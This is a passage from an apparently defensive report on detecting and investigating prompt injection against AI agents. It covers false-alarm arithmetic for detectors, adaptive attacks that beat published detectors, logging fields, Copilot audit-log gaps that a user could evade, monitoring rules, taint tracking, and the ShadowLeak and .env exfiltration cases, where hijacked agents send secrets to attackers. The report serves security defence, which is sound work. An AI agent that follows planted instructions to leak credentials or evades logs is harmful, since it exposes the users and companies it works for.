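In the .env attack, the agent sends the documentation page to the provider so that the model can read it. A network detector could find the hidden text at that point. But Defender's version works only for listed agents, and not for those that use certificate pinning, which makes a program reject any connection that security software has opened for inspection. It also doesn't cover connections over HTTP/3, a newer web protocol.

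Neither of Appel's lists includes Codex, Cursor or scripts that employees write to call a model, though Defender can discover Codex and Cursor. For such agents, the company has only EDR records and whatever DLP recognises in the outgoing data. Agents that run in Microsoft's cloud have separate protection, which Trent says covers only tool calls that go through certain Microsoft services or tools registered with them.

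### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000,000 tool responses, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious responses (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

The detector raises 90 true alerts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless responses, which adds 9,999 false alerts, so only 0.9% of the 10,089 alerts are real. If an analyst spends three minutes on each false alert, clearing them takes about 500 hours.

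In general, if a share *p* of responses is malicious, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, then the share of alerts that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Better recall hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 malicious responses would raise the share only to 1.0%. Lowering the false positive rate makes much more difference:

| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
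|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, almost half of the alerts are real, and most security teams could investigate 190 alerts. A usable detector therefore needs a false positive rate of around one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than the 1% that researchers often use as their target.

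On the recipe assistant, PVDetector's lowest false positive rate was 0.34%. If it performed equally well on tool responses, which nobody has tested, and caught every attack, about 3% of its alerts would be real. Tests this small also can't establish the rates that a company needs. Wang, Xiao and colleagues had at most 400 harmless queries left after setting the threshold, so 0.34% is one false alarm. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

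#### What could improve the odds

The rate of 100 malicious responses in a million is an assumption. Unit 42 counted 531 domains serving the same injection, but that count doesn't measure how often agents read such text. If 1,000 responses in a million were malicious, the original detector would raise 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts would be real. An agent that reads email from strangers may well encounter more injections than one that reads a company's own code.

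False alerts take less work to clear when they share a cause. If one documentation page causes 500 of them, an analyst can approve the page once and clear them all. Wang, Zou and colleagues also suggest that AgentWatcher check only tool calls that could do harm, which reduces the number of harmless events it checks.

A company can also send everything that one detector flags to a second, slower one. If the second also had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because both detectors may flag the same harmless text, such as documentation full of commands.

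False alarms are a problem in block mode too. Each one interrupts someone's work, and 9,999 interruptions could easily lead programmers to ask for the feature to be turned off.

### Attacks adapted to the detector

All these calculations assume that a detector's recall in real use matches its recall in tests. Most tests use a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows or learns how the defence behaves and revises the attack until it works.

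Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and other companies. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own safety rules. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

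Four of the 12 were detectors that read text separately from the main model. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the Protect AI detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard may have resisted more attacks partly because it flags more text overall, since it also flagged many harmless outputs in Liu's test. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios. An automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on the same set.

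Using several detectors at once did not solve the problem. Many successful injections looked like routine workplace instructions, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag them without also flagging a lot more harmless text. Alice's email posed the same difficulty, except that an attacker is looking for the ambiguity.

The study deliberately favoured the attacker by assuming plenty of computing power and letting the automated attacks on the detectors use the detector's own scores. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether a company's detector flagged it. But many detectors are free to download, and an attacker can buy a commercial one to practise on. The results show that a determined attacker can get past these detectors, but not how often real attackers will make the effort.

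#### Adaptive tests of the 2026 detectors

The newer detectors have had much less adaptive testing than this. Wang, Zou and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks on AgentWatcher, including two in which a program repeatedly revised the injection. The attacks succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 21% to 60% without AgentWatcher. The researchers ran these tests only on code completion, not on agents using tools, and held no competition among human attackers. They acknowledge that defending against strong adaptive attacks is still very hard.

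Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested PVDetector against an adaptive attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could read the model's internal state. It detected every attack, and making the attack harder to detect also made it less likely to work on the model. This suggests that the detector measures something the attack cannot easily do without. But the test used only one attack method and 50 queries, again with the user as the attacker. Song and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, and Microsoft's guide to runtime protection reports no adaptive tests.

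The low miss rates of 2026 are therefore not evidence that newer detectors have overcome the problem that Nasr and colleagues found. Detectors are still worth running against attackers who don't adapt, such as whoever put the same file on 531 domains, and Nasr and colleagues also consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a company should expect an attacker who targets it specifically to eventually get an injection past its detectors without triggering an alert.

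## Recording prompts, responses and tool calls

When the detectors miss an injection, the company may learn of it only later, for example when someone uses a stolen password. An investigator then has to work out what happened from whatever the company recorded at the time.

### What device and network records leave open

Suppose the .env attack succeeded and the company has only EDR and network records. They show that a coding agent contacted a documentation site, opened .env and then connected to an unfamiliar address. An injection in the documentation would explain this, but so would a programmer who told the agent to send the file. One of the agent's tools might have contained malware that read the file itself. Or the model might have made a bad decision on its own, such as uploading the project's settings to a debugging service.

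The company needs to know whether the cause was an injection or a malicious tool. After an injection, it should block the page that contained it and find out which other agents read that page. If a tool was malicious, blocking the page achieves nothing, and the company has to remove the tool from every machine.

To establish that an injection happened, the investigator needs the text that the model read at the time. Visiting the documentation site again may not recover it. The connection was probably encrypted, so the network record may contain the site's name but not the page's address. Even if the investigator finds the page, the attacker may have removed the hidden text since then, or may show it only to agents.

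### The NCSC's advice on logging

David C advises developers to first work out how an attacker might corrupt their system, what the attacker would want and what normal use looks like, and then to log enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include the model's full input and output, its use of tools, and its API calls (requests to other software).

David C also recommends watching for failed tool and API calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. An early version of the .env attack might fail because it requests a file the project doesn't have or uses an address the firewall blocks. Either failure could alert the company before any secrets leak.

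This helps only if the attacker tests the injection on the company's own agent. Anyone can install a popular coding agent, so an attacker can refine the injection on their own copy and leave no failures in the company's log. Agents also fail often during harmless work, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its attempts to download Python. A failed call is a reason to check the rest of the session, but weak evidence of an attack by itself.

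### What a useful record contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for telemetry so that one company's software can read another's records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for recording model calls, document retrieval and tool calls. Some fields are marked "opt-in", so software should leave them out unless the user turns them on.

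The table compares these fields with what an investigator would need after an injection.

| What to record | What it helps establish | OpenTelemetry's fields |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Which events belong together | Required when available |
| User | Whose request and permissions the agent was using | None |
| Agent and its version | Which software acted | Separate conventions for agents |
| Model version | Which model to use when repeating the session | Requested model required when available; responding model recommended |
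| System instructions | What the operator told the model to do | Opt-in |
| User's prompt | What the user asked for | Opt-in |
| Retrieved items and their sources | Where an injection came from | Retrieved documents are opt-in |
| Model's output | What the model answered or decided to do | Opt-in |
| Tool name | What kind of action the agent took | Recommended |
| Tool arguments | Which file or address was involved | Opt-in |
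| Tool result | What came back | Opt-in |
| Approval decision | Whether a person allowed the action | None |
| Identifier shared with EDR | Which process and connection a tool call produced | Tool-call ID recommended, but no link to EDR |

The approval record should show whether the user clicked to approve the action or it was approved automatically under the agent's settings. It should also include what the user saw before clicking, because someone who approved "run the setup script" did not knowingly approve a script that sends out a password.

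OpenTelemetry calls for recording at least an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document. With only those, an investigator has to look the document up later, when it may have changed. Saving the text preserves what was retrieved, and saving the source helps the investigator find out who wrote it. Sobolik's *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data* suggests tracing an unexpected passage back to the database it came from, then checking that database's own log to see how the passage got there. The guide is for customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but the method works with any product that keeps both records.

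The record should also include the descriptions of all the tools offered to the model. The model reads these descriptions before choosing a tool, so a malicious description can influence it even if the agent never uses that tool. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the description of a tool that runs, but advises against recording the full list by default because it can be very long.

Linking a tool call to EDR records takes some extra work because the EDR sensor doesn't normally receive the call's ID. The program that runs the agent's tools can save the ID of each process it starts, along with the machine's name and the time, which is needed because operating systems reuse process IDs. If the agent opens files itself without starting another program, all its calls have the same process ID, and the investigator has to match them by time and file name. This work is probably worthwhile, since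 most detectors in ACE did better with application records and system calls together than with either alone.

### What the defaults leave out

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log of the .env attack would contain tool names, the model's name, timing and token counts, but not the programmer's question, the documentation page or the address that received the secrets. Failed calls would be in the log because OpenTelemetry requires an error type whenever an operation fails, but an analyst could not see what the agent had been trying to do.

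OpenTelemetry gives reasonable grounds for these defaults. Prompts and responses are often large and sensitive, so storing them can be expensive or break privacy rules, and the staff who keep a service running may have no right to read them. OpenTelemetry also lets operators include the text in the ordinary telemetry, which suits testing before release, or save it in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference in the telemetry. It recommends the separate store for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes.

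The separate store can also keep sessions that sampling would discard. Companies often keep only a sample of their telemetry to save money. If they keep one session in ten, chosen at random, they have a 90% chance of losing the only session that contained an attack. OpenTelemetry says that software with an upload function for separate storage should run it whether or not the session is in the sample.

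These conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they moved to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they had no official release, their status was still "Development", and capturing text was still opt-in. The levels in the table come from the version before the move, so a company should check the exact fields its software produces.

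A company also has to get its agents to produce the records. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that can observe Linux programs without changes to their source code. This may help with agents that have no logging of their own, but a company would need to test whether it captures their prompts and tool results.

### The .env attack as a log

Here is what a linked log of the attack might contain:

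| Entry | Recorded by | Contents | Identifiers | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | The programmer's question, system instructions, user, and agent and model versions | Session 41 | The task |
| 2 | Agent | Request to fetch the documentation page, approved automatically | Session 41, call A | |
| 3 | Agent | Address and full text of the page, including the hidden instruction | Session 41, call A | **The cause** |
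| 4 | Agent | Request to read .env, approved automatically | Session 41, call B, process 7310 | **The action** |
| 5 | EDR | A process opens .env | Process 7310 | |
| 6 | Agent | Contents of .env, with the secrets redacted | Session 41, call B | The data at risk |
| 7 | Agent | Request to send the contents to an outside address, approved automatically | Session 41, call C, process 7342 | The attempted theft |
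| 8 | Network sensor on the laptop | A process sends 2 kilobytes to that address | Process 7342 | **The loss** |

Entry 8 shows that data left the laptop, but encryption probably hides what it was. The investigator can look for that in entry 7, which includes the data the agent asked the tool to send. Without entry 8, the investigator would know only that the agent had tried to send the secrets, since a firewall might have blocked the connection.

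A company with only device and network records would have entries 5 and 8, which fit all the explanations given earlier. Adding OpenTelemetry's default records would show that the agent fetched, read and sent something, but only the full text in entry 3 shows where the idea came from.

Even that entry does not strictly prove that the hidden text caused the theft. Models ignore some injections, and the programmer might have asked for the file. But in the log, the programmer's question has nothing to do with .env, and the outside address appears first in the documentation page and then in the agent's request to send the file. That match would be hard to explain without the injection.

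The investigator can test the explanation by repeating the session in an isolated environment with fake secrets, with and without the hidden text. Models can respond differently to the same input, so each version needs several runs. If the agent reads .env only when the hidden text is present, the injection very likely caused it. To repeat the session, the investigator needs a record of the system instructions, the model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The test may still be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

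Some companies collect these records at a gateway, a server that passes requests between agents and model providers. In the .env attack, a gateway would receive the documentation page when the agent sent it to the model, and the tool calls when the model replied. Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells a gateway, acknowledges that gateways miss work the agent does locally and any traffic that bypasses them. The gateway's records could therefore show that the model returned a tool call to read .env, but not that the laptop opened the file or made the final connection.

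Application records also have gaps. After an attack like the 0DIN demonstration, the company would need EDR records to find out what the setup command did.

### Secrets and personal data in the logs

Without redaction, entry 6 would put every password from .env into the log. People without access to the project might then be able to read them, and an attacker who broke into the logging system could collect secrets from every programmer at once. Prompts can also contain medical details, customers' names or private complaints about colleagues.

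Software can replace secrets before it saves a log entry. If it replaces each one with the word "redacted", the investigator can't tell whether the password in entry 6 was the one sent out in entry 7. A keyed hash preserves this connection by using a key stored elsewhere to turn each secret into a code, so the same password always produces the same code. Someone who steals only the log can't recover a weak password by hashing guesses, as they could with an ordinary hash, because they don't have the key.

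Keyed hashes still won't match if the agent encodes the password before sending it. The software also has to detect a secret before it can replace it, so it will miss many that DLP misses.

Redaction can also remove the evidence of an attack. A privacy rule that deletes email and web addresses may delete the address where the attacker wanted data sent. Software that removes invisible characters or comments from web pages may delete the injection, so that the logged page looks harmless. Shortening long entries may also remove the injection.

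A company can reduce this problem by keeping a redacted copy for analysts' everyday work and an encrypted original in a separate store that only a few people can open for an investigation. The original contains secrets as well as evidence, so the company has to protect that store very well. It could still replace recognised passwords in both copies, since investigators rarely need to read them.

Choosing how long to keep the text involves a similar trade-off. Deleting it after 30 days limits the damage if the logs leak, but an investigator who starts on day 40 may no longer have entry 3. A company could delete the text earlier than the other fields, but keep the whole session whenever something in it raises an alert. That doesn't help with an attack that raised no alert, so companies with valuable secrets may want to keep the text for longer. Wang recommends deciding what to filter, how long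 to keep it and who can read it before turning on text capture.

Logs can create legal work too. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand the files that a log shows Copilot consulted for an employee. The demand could include files that Copilot opened only briefly while searching for an answer.

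### What Microsoft records about Copilot

With Copilot, the company depends on Microsoft for most of these records because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft automatically creates audit records for customers who have auditing turned on. Each record lists the user, the time, the model and the files or emails that Copilot used, including their sensitivity labels. It can also include the agent's ID and version.

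The Copilot audit record includes IDs for the prompt and response but not their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says Microsoft leaves the text out for privacy and security. According to TechInformed's report on Microsoft's June 2026 guide, investigators can find the text in two other Purview tools, one for legal searches and one for AI data security. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar arrangement, with the text stored separately.

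Each file or email in the record can have a flag showing that Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. Another flag marks a suspected jailbreak in the user's prompt, which, according to TechInformed, the guide treats as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation. A missing injection flag is only weak evidence that a file or email is free of injections, because the detector can miss them, as Microsoft's classifier did with the EchoLeak email.

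A complete record could still have helped with EchoLeak. It would have listed the malicious email among the sources Copilot used, and the investigator could have opened the email in the employee's mailbox. A reference to a source is often enough when the company keeps the original, but it's much less useful for an outside web page that the attacker can change.

Microsoft (2026) says its records let investigators establish what happened and judge whether it was normal use, a policy violation or a sign of an attack. This seems too optimistic when the answer depends on the wording of a prompt or document, because investigators then need the other tools. TechInformed adds that some agents don't require users to log in, so it may be hard to tell who used them. The method also assumes that Microsoft's records are complete.

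### The missing Copilot entries

In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording in the audit log that it had used that file. He was testing a product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a user could cause this by wording the request in a particular way, though it could also happen by accident.

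There was also no ordinary file-access entry, because when Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft records it as a Copilot interaction, not as a file opened by that person. An employee about to leave for a competitor could therefore have used Copilot to read documents without leaving the usual evidence. An injection might have been able to do the same by changing how Copilot answered, although Korman did not test this.

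Korman reported the problem in early July, and Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July. Microsoft later said it would complete the fix on 17 August. It rated the vulnerability "important", one level below "critical", and did not give it a CVE, a public identifier that companies use to track vulnerabilities. Microsoft first said this was because customers did not need to act. When Korman pointed out that this contradicted its published policy, Microsoft said the rating was too low for a CVE.

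On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. The fix corrected new log entries without requiring customers to update anything, but it did not correct old ones. Copilot may have opened a file before 18 August even if the log has no record of it. Without an announcement, many investigators would not have known this.

According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, had described the problem before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. For a year after that public demonstration, customers relied on a log that a user could evade with a simple request. heise's headline claim that Copilot "falsified" access logs is a little strong, because the reports describe missing information, not false entries.

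Office 365 IT Pros ran a single test of the fix in August 2025, independently of Microsoft, and found that the audit record listed the files Copilot had used.

#### Testing a supplier's log

Weeks later, Datadog found another gap, this time in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change were missing from the log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published it. An outsider could then have used the agent to extract data, with no record of the changes or the conversation.

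Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog still saw the two events only some of the time. Datadog sells monitoring software and has an interest in such findings, but Microsoft confirmed the original fault.

Datadog found the gap by making each change itself, waiting 24 hours and checking whether it appeared in the log. Any customer can run the same test with a test account and a harmless file. The test is worth repeating regularly because logging that works one month may fail the next. OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

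For an agent on a laptop, the company can also compare the agent's log with the independent record kept by EDR. If EDR shows the agent opening .env but the agent's log has no matching tool call, either an entry is missing from the log or a program opened the file without a tool call. A hijacked agent with the programmer's permissions may be able to edit its own log, so the log needs protection. Sending each entry to another machine as soon as the agent writes it makes the evidence much harder to erase.

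## Monitoring agent behaviour and API activity

A full log lets an investigator reconstruct the .env attack after the secrets have leaked. Monitoring software can also read the log entries as they arrive and raise an alert while the agent is still working. It checks which tools the agent calls, in what order, with what data and for which user. It doesn't have to detect the hidden text, so an attacker gains little by rewording the injection if the agent still has to open .env and send it somewhere.

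### Comparing actions with the task

The most direct method is to compare each tool call with what the user asked for. *ActGuard* and Argus both do this in some form. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions another such system, Task Shield, which checks whether a proposed action still serves the user's task. In the .env attack, the programmer asked a question about the project, and answering it didn't require an upload to an unknown server.

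Real requests are often less specific. "Get the tests passing" might require the agent to install software, start a database and read .env, none of which the programmer mentioned. A strict monitor would interrupt all of that, but a lenient one could let an attacker choose actions that fit the task. If the programmer had asked the agent to put the project online, reading .env and contacting an outside server would both be reasonable, and only the server's address would be wrong.

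### Three rules for the .env attack

A company can also write fixed rules that need only the log. Here are three that the .env attack would trigger, each with a harmless task that would trigger it too:

| Raise an alert when the agent... | Why the attack triggers it | Harmless task that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. reads a credentials file, and the user's request doesn't mention logins, settings or deployment | The programmer only asked a question about the project | Finding out why a test fails, when the cause is a missing database address in .env |
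| 2. sends data to an address that no agent in the company has contacted in 30 days, within ten tool calls of reading a credentials file | The attacker's address is new | Connecting the project to a new payment service |
| 3. sends data to an address that came from a tool response, and that is neither in the user's request nor on the company's approved list | The address came from the documentation page | Sending a diagnostic file to a supplier's support address, as its manual instructs |

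The monitor can check rules 2 and 3 before the software carries out the tool call, so it could stop the secrets from leaving. Rule 1 fires earlier but will probably cause the most false alarms, so a company might just record its matches and use them as supporting evidence.

Requiring all three rules to match would reduce the false alarms, but some ordinary tasks would still trigger them all. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to add an error-reporting service to a project. The agent reads the service's documentation, opens .env to add an access key, and sends a test report to the address in the documentation.

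However, the test report contains one key, which belongs to the service receiving it, while the attack sends every secret in .env. A fourth rule could therefore raise an alert when more than one value from the file goes to the same new address. It would miss secrets that the agent encoded first. It would also miss a command that names the file without including its contents, so the monitor would have to look for the file's name as well.

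### Learning what is normal

Instead of writing rules, a company can use software that learns from past sessions. Suppose the company has records of an agent reading a credentials file 10,000 times. The agent's next tool call ran a program 6,000 times, edited a file 3,500 times, contacted a familiar address 490 times and contacted a new address 10 times. The estimated probability of contacting a new address right after reading a credentials file is therefore 0.1%. Software that flags any sequence with a probability below 0.5% would flag the .env attack.

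It would also have flagged the ten earlier cases, which may all have been harmless. If one was an undetected attack, the software now rates that attack as slightly more normal. Looking at longer sequences gives more context but requires much more data. With 20 kinds of tool call, there are 400 possible pairs but 160,000 possible sequences of four, so many harmless sequences will be new to the software.

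Normal behaviour also changes when the company updates its agents. A new model version may do the same work in a different order, which could cause problems like those one classifier in the ACE tests had with an unfamiliar agent.

The most useful measurement depends on the attack. An unusual volume of data might reveal the theft of a project's whole history, which was the purpose of the text on the 531 domains. Volume would not reveal the .env attack, because 2 kilobytes is far less than a coding agent normally sends to its model provider. A connection to a new destination is a better sign of that attack.

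A monitor can also flag an agent that requests new permissions, such as write access to a code repository it has only ever read. But the programmer may have given the agent a new job, so the request isn't proof of prompt injection, and neither are repeated failures.

### Tracing a tool call back to untrusted text

Information-flow tracking is used to find the text that led to an action. Programmers have long used it on ordinary software, where they call it taint analysis. The tracking software marks data from an untrusted source, copies the mark whenever the program copies the data, and raises an alert if marked data reaches a sensitive operation. On a website, for example, it could mark the text a visitor enters and raise an alert if that text reaches a database query.

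This kind of tracking doesn't transfer easily to language models. Once a marked web page is in the context window, it could influence everything the model writes afterwards. If the tracking software marks all of that output, every tool call after the first web page carries a mark, so the marks are useless. If it marks only exact copies, it misses anything the model rewords. The software therefore has to estimate which text influenced which tool call.

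#### How NeuroTaint works

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, makes this estimate from an agent's log. The company first lists two kinds of tools. "Sources" are tools whose results may contain an attacker's text, such as web search and email. "Sinks" are tools that can do harm, such as by sending email, running code or posting data to the web. A company worried about the .env attack would probably want to count the reading of credentials as a sink too.

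NeuroTaint then builds a graph connecting each source to the later tool calls that its text could have reached. If the agent saves some of the text in long-term memory, NeuroTaint saves the mark with it. In one test scenario, an agent stored a confidential financial forecast and used it in a report three days later. The saved mark linked the report to the original document, even though the two sessions had separate logs.

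For each sink call, NeuroTaint runs up to five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Planted marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the end of the text that a source returns. If the code appears in the sink call, the agent must have copied it.
2. **Shared text.** It divides the length of the text that the source and the sink call have in common by the length of the shorter of the two. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
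3. **Similar meaning.** It compares the embeddings of the two texts. A similarity of 0.60 or more normally counts as a match.
4. **Fragments.** It splits the source into passages of a few sentences and compares each one separately, because a single injected line hardly affects the embedding of a long page.
5. **Would it have happened anyway?** If the other checks find nothing, it replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a message that the search found no results. A language model then judges whether the agent would still have made the call.

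In the .env attack, the planted marker would probably not appear in the sink call, because the agent copies an address from the page but not the end of the page, where the marker is. The result of the shared-text check depends on how the agent sends the data. If the tool call has a separate field for the address, the whole field also appears in the page, and the result is 1. But if the agent writes one 2,000-character command containing the secrets and a 30-character address, the address contributes only 30/2,000, or 0.015.

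The fifth check could still catch that command, because without the page, the agent would have had no reason to send the secrets. It is also the only check that can catch an attack whose text leaves no trace in the sink call. In one scenario, a poisoned search result made an agent send its findings to an outside server instead of passing them to its usual next tool. However, the language model only predicts what the agent would have done, because NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent. The model also reads the original text, so an injection might influence its answer.

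#### Results

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source was meant to reach or influence a sink. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200 scenarios, so 92.1% of its alerts were correct. FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a path connects a source to a sink, found 108 flows and wrongly flagged 106 scenarios.

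| Evidence needed to find the flow | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Effect on the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |

Most of the flows NeuroTaint missed involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory. Most of its false alarms occurred when an agent wrote about the same topic as a source or already had the information in it.

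The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. FIDES raised no alerts on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it did not work properly with them. On the other 16, it found 108 of 160 flows (67.5%), though it wrongly flagged 106 of 160 scenarios. The scenarios also focus on the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find.

Cai and colleagues also used two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which test only whether an agent did something unsafe. NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost identically on both. NeuroTaint's advantage therefore seems to be in identifying which text influenced which action, and it may be no better than FIDES at detecting dangerous actions.

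NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the flows when the agents used Claude Opus 4.6. But the benchmark counts every intended flow, even if the model doesn't follow the injection and nothing reaches the sink, so some of the apparent misses were attacks that failed.

#### From influence to harm

NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in 200 scenarios, a rate of 8%, which is far too high for a busy company. Cai and colleagues reduced it by having a second language model review everything that NeuroTaint flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed all 16 but kept only 126 of the real flows. These results are encouraging, but 200 scenarios are too few to establish a false positive rate near one in 10,000.

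Even a correct alert shows only that untrusted text influenced the agent, which documentation is supposed to do. If an agent runs a command from a manual's installation instructions, NeuroTaint can correctly report that the manual led to the command, but someone still has to decide whether the command was harmful.

NeuroTaint also checks sessions after they end, so it wouldn't stop the .env attack, but it could help an investigator find the page responsible. Checking an agent run takes 0.25 seconds on average, which is fast enough to cover many sessions. However, NeuroTaint needs a complete log, including the model's intermediate reasoning, and a company may not be able to get one for an agent that runs on someone else's servers.

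### ShadowLeak: data theft from OpenAI's servers

Radware (2025), a security vendor, demonstrated the problem with an attack it named ShadowLeak. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that does multi-step research and can read a user's email if the user connects a mailbox. Radware sent a Gmail account an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to look through the mailbox, the agent read the email, collected private data from other messages, and sent that data to the attacker's server in the URL of a web request.

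Deep Research runs in OpenAI's cloud, so the web request came from there. The stolen data went from Google's servers to OpenAI's and then to the attacker's. Unlike in EchoLeak, it never passed through the customer's devices or network, so no EDR or DLP product there could have inspected it.

Radware reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, and told Radware about the fix on 3 September. Radware made the attack public on 18 September. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek mentions any real victims.

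The attack only worked if the user asked Deep Research to do something with the mailbox, so Radware's description of it as needing no clicks or prompts is slightly misleading. But this is an ordinary request, and the user didn't have to open the malicious email.

Radware recommends checking continuously that an agent's actions match the user's goals. To work here, the check would have to do more than flag new addresses, because Deep Research routinely opens unfamiliar websites and would trigger such a rule constantly. The address in this attack was suspicious because it contained text from the mailbox. The injected instructions also told the agent to retry failed requests, so a series of similar failures might have been another sign. OpenAI could look for both signs in its own systems, but the customer had no access to that traffic.

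### Records from connected services

Radware says that ShadowLeak is nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. This is true on the customer's own network, but the agent had to retrieve the emails from the mail service, which may have logged the access.

If the mail service logs each message that a connected application opens, an investigator can work out which messages the agent might have leaked. Detecting the theft from this log would be harder because the user asked the agent to read the mailbox, but it might be possible if the agent opened messages unrelated to the request, such as old emails about salaries when the user asked for a summary of today's mail.

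Records of access grants show who was at risk. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that a user connects an outside service by signing in to it and approving specific permissions. The service then gives OpenAI a token that lets ChatGPT use the service without the user's password. A company with a list of these grants could find every employee who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT, check what each had approved and revoke the tokens if necessary.

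Companies can also look for the use of stolen tokens. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that its app requests come from, so a request that uses ChatGPT's token from anywhere else is suspicious. OpenAI also keeps the tokens out of the model's input, which makes them harder to steal through prompt injection. Neither measure would stop an attack like ShadowLeak, in which the real agent uses a valid token from OpenAI's own servers.

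All these searches are easier when the agent has its own identity. If the agent uses an employee's account and the service logs only the account name, an analyst can't separate the agent's activity from the employee's. With a separate account, or a log that also names the connected application, the analyst can search for records the agent opened for the first time. Some of the results would come from harmless work, such as opening a new set of accounts at the end of the year.

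Connected services can show what the agent read but not why it read it or where it sent the data afterwards. For that, the company needs records from the AI provider.

### What AI providers offer in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all give some business customers access to records of their AI products, but the contents differ:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
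|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the records | Enterprise and Edu customers | Enterprise customers | Customers with auditing turned on |
| Prompts and responses | Full messages | Full text, with some exceptions | IDs only, with the text in other tools |
| What the agent read | Results from connected apps, depending on the app | Text of tool results, shortened by default | References to files and emails |
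| An important gap | Applications built on OpenAI's API | Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud or use an API key | The text of the files and emails |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI launched its Compliance Logs Platform in December 2025, three months after Radware published ShadowLeak. The platform usually provides log files within minutes of the activity, and nobody can alter them. Elastic, whose software can import these files, lists eight kinds of log: sign-ins, connections to apps, requests to those apps, administrative changes, conversations, custom agents, Codex activity and Codex security findings.

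After an attack like ShadowLeak, the log of app requests might show that the agent searched the mailbox and received the malicious email. But none of the eight logs is specifically for web pages that ChatGPT opens from OpenAI's servers. A company can test whether any of them records these pages anyway by asking Deep Research to open a page on a web server the company controls, then searching the logs for the full address.

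OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* tells customers to check what the logs cover for each app before relying on them. It also says the platform isn't available on ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. Elastic says OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, so a company that wants to keep them longer has to save its own copies.

The logs also leave out applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's API, according to Enkrypt AI, which sells protection for such applications. The developers can record the prompts and responses themselves, since their software sends and receives them.

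#### Anthropic

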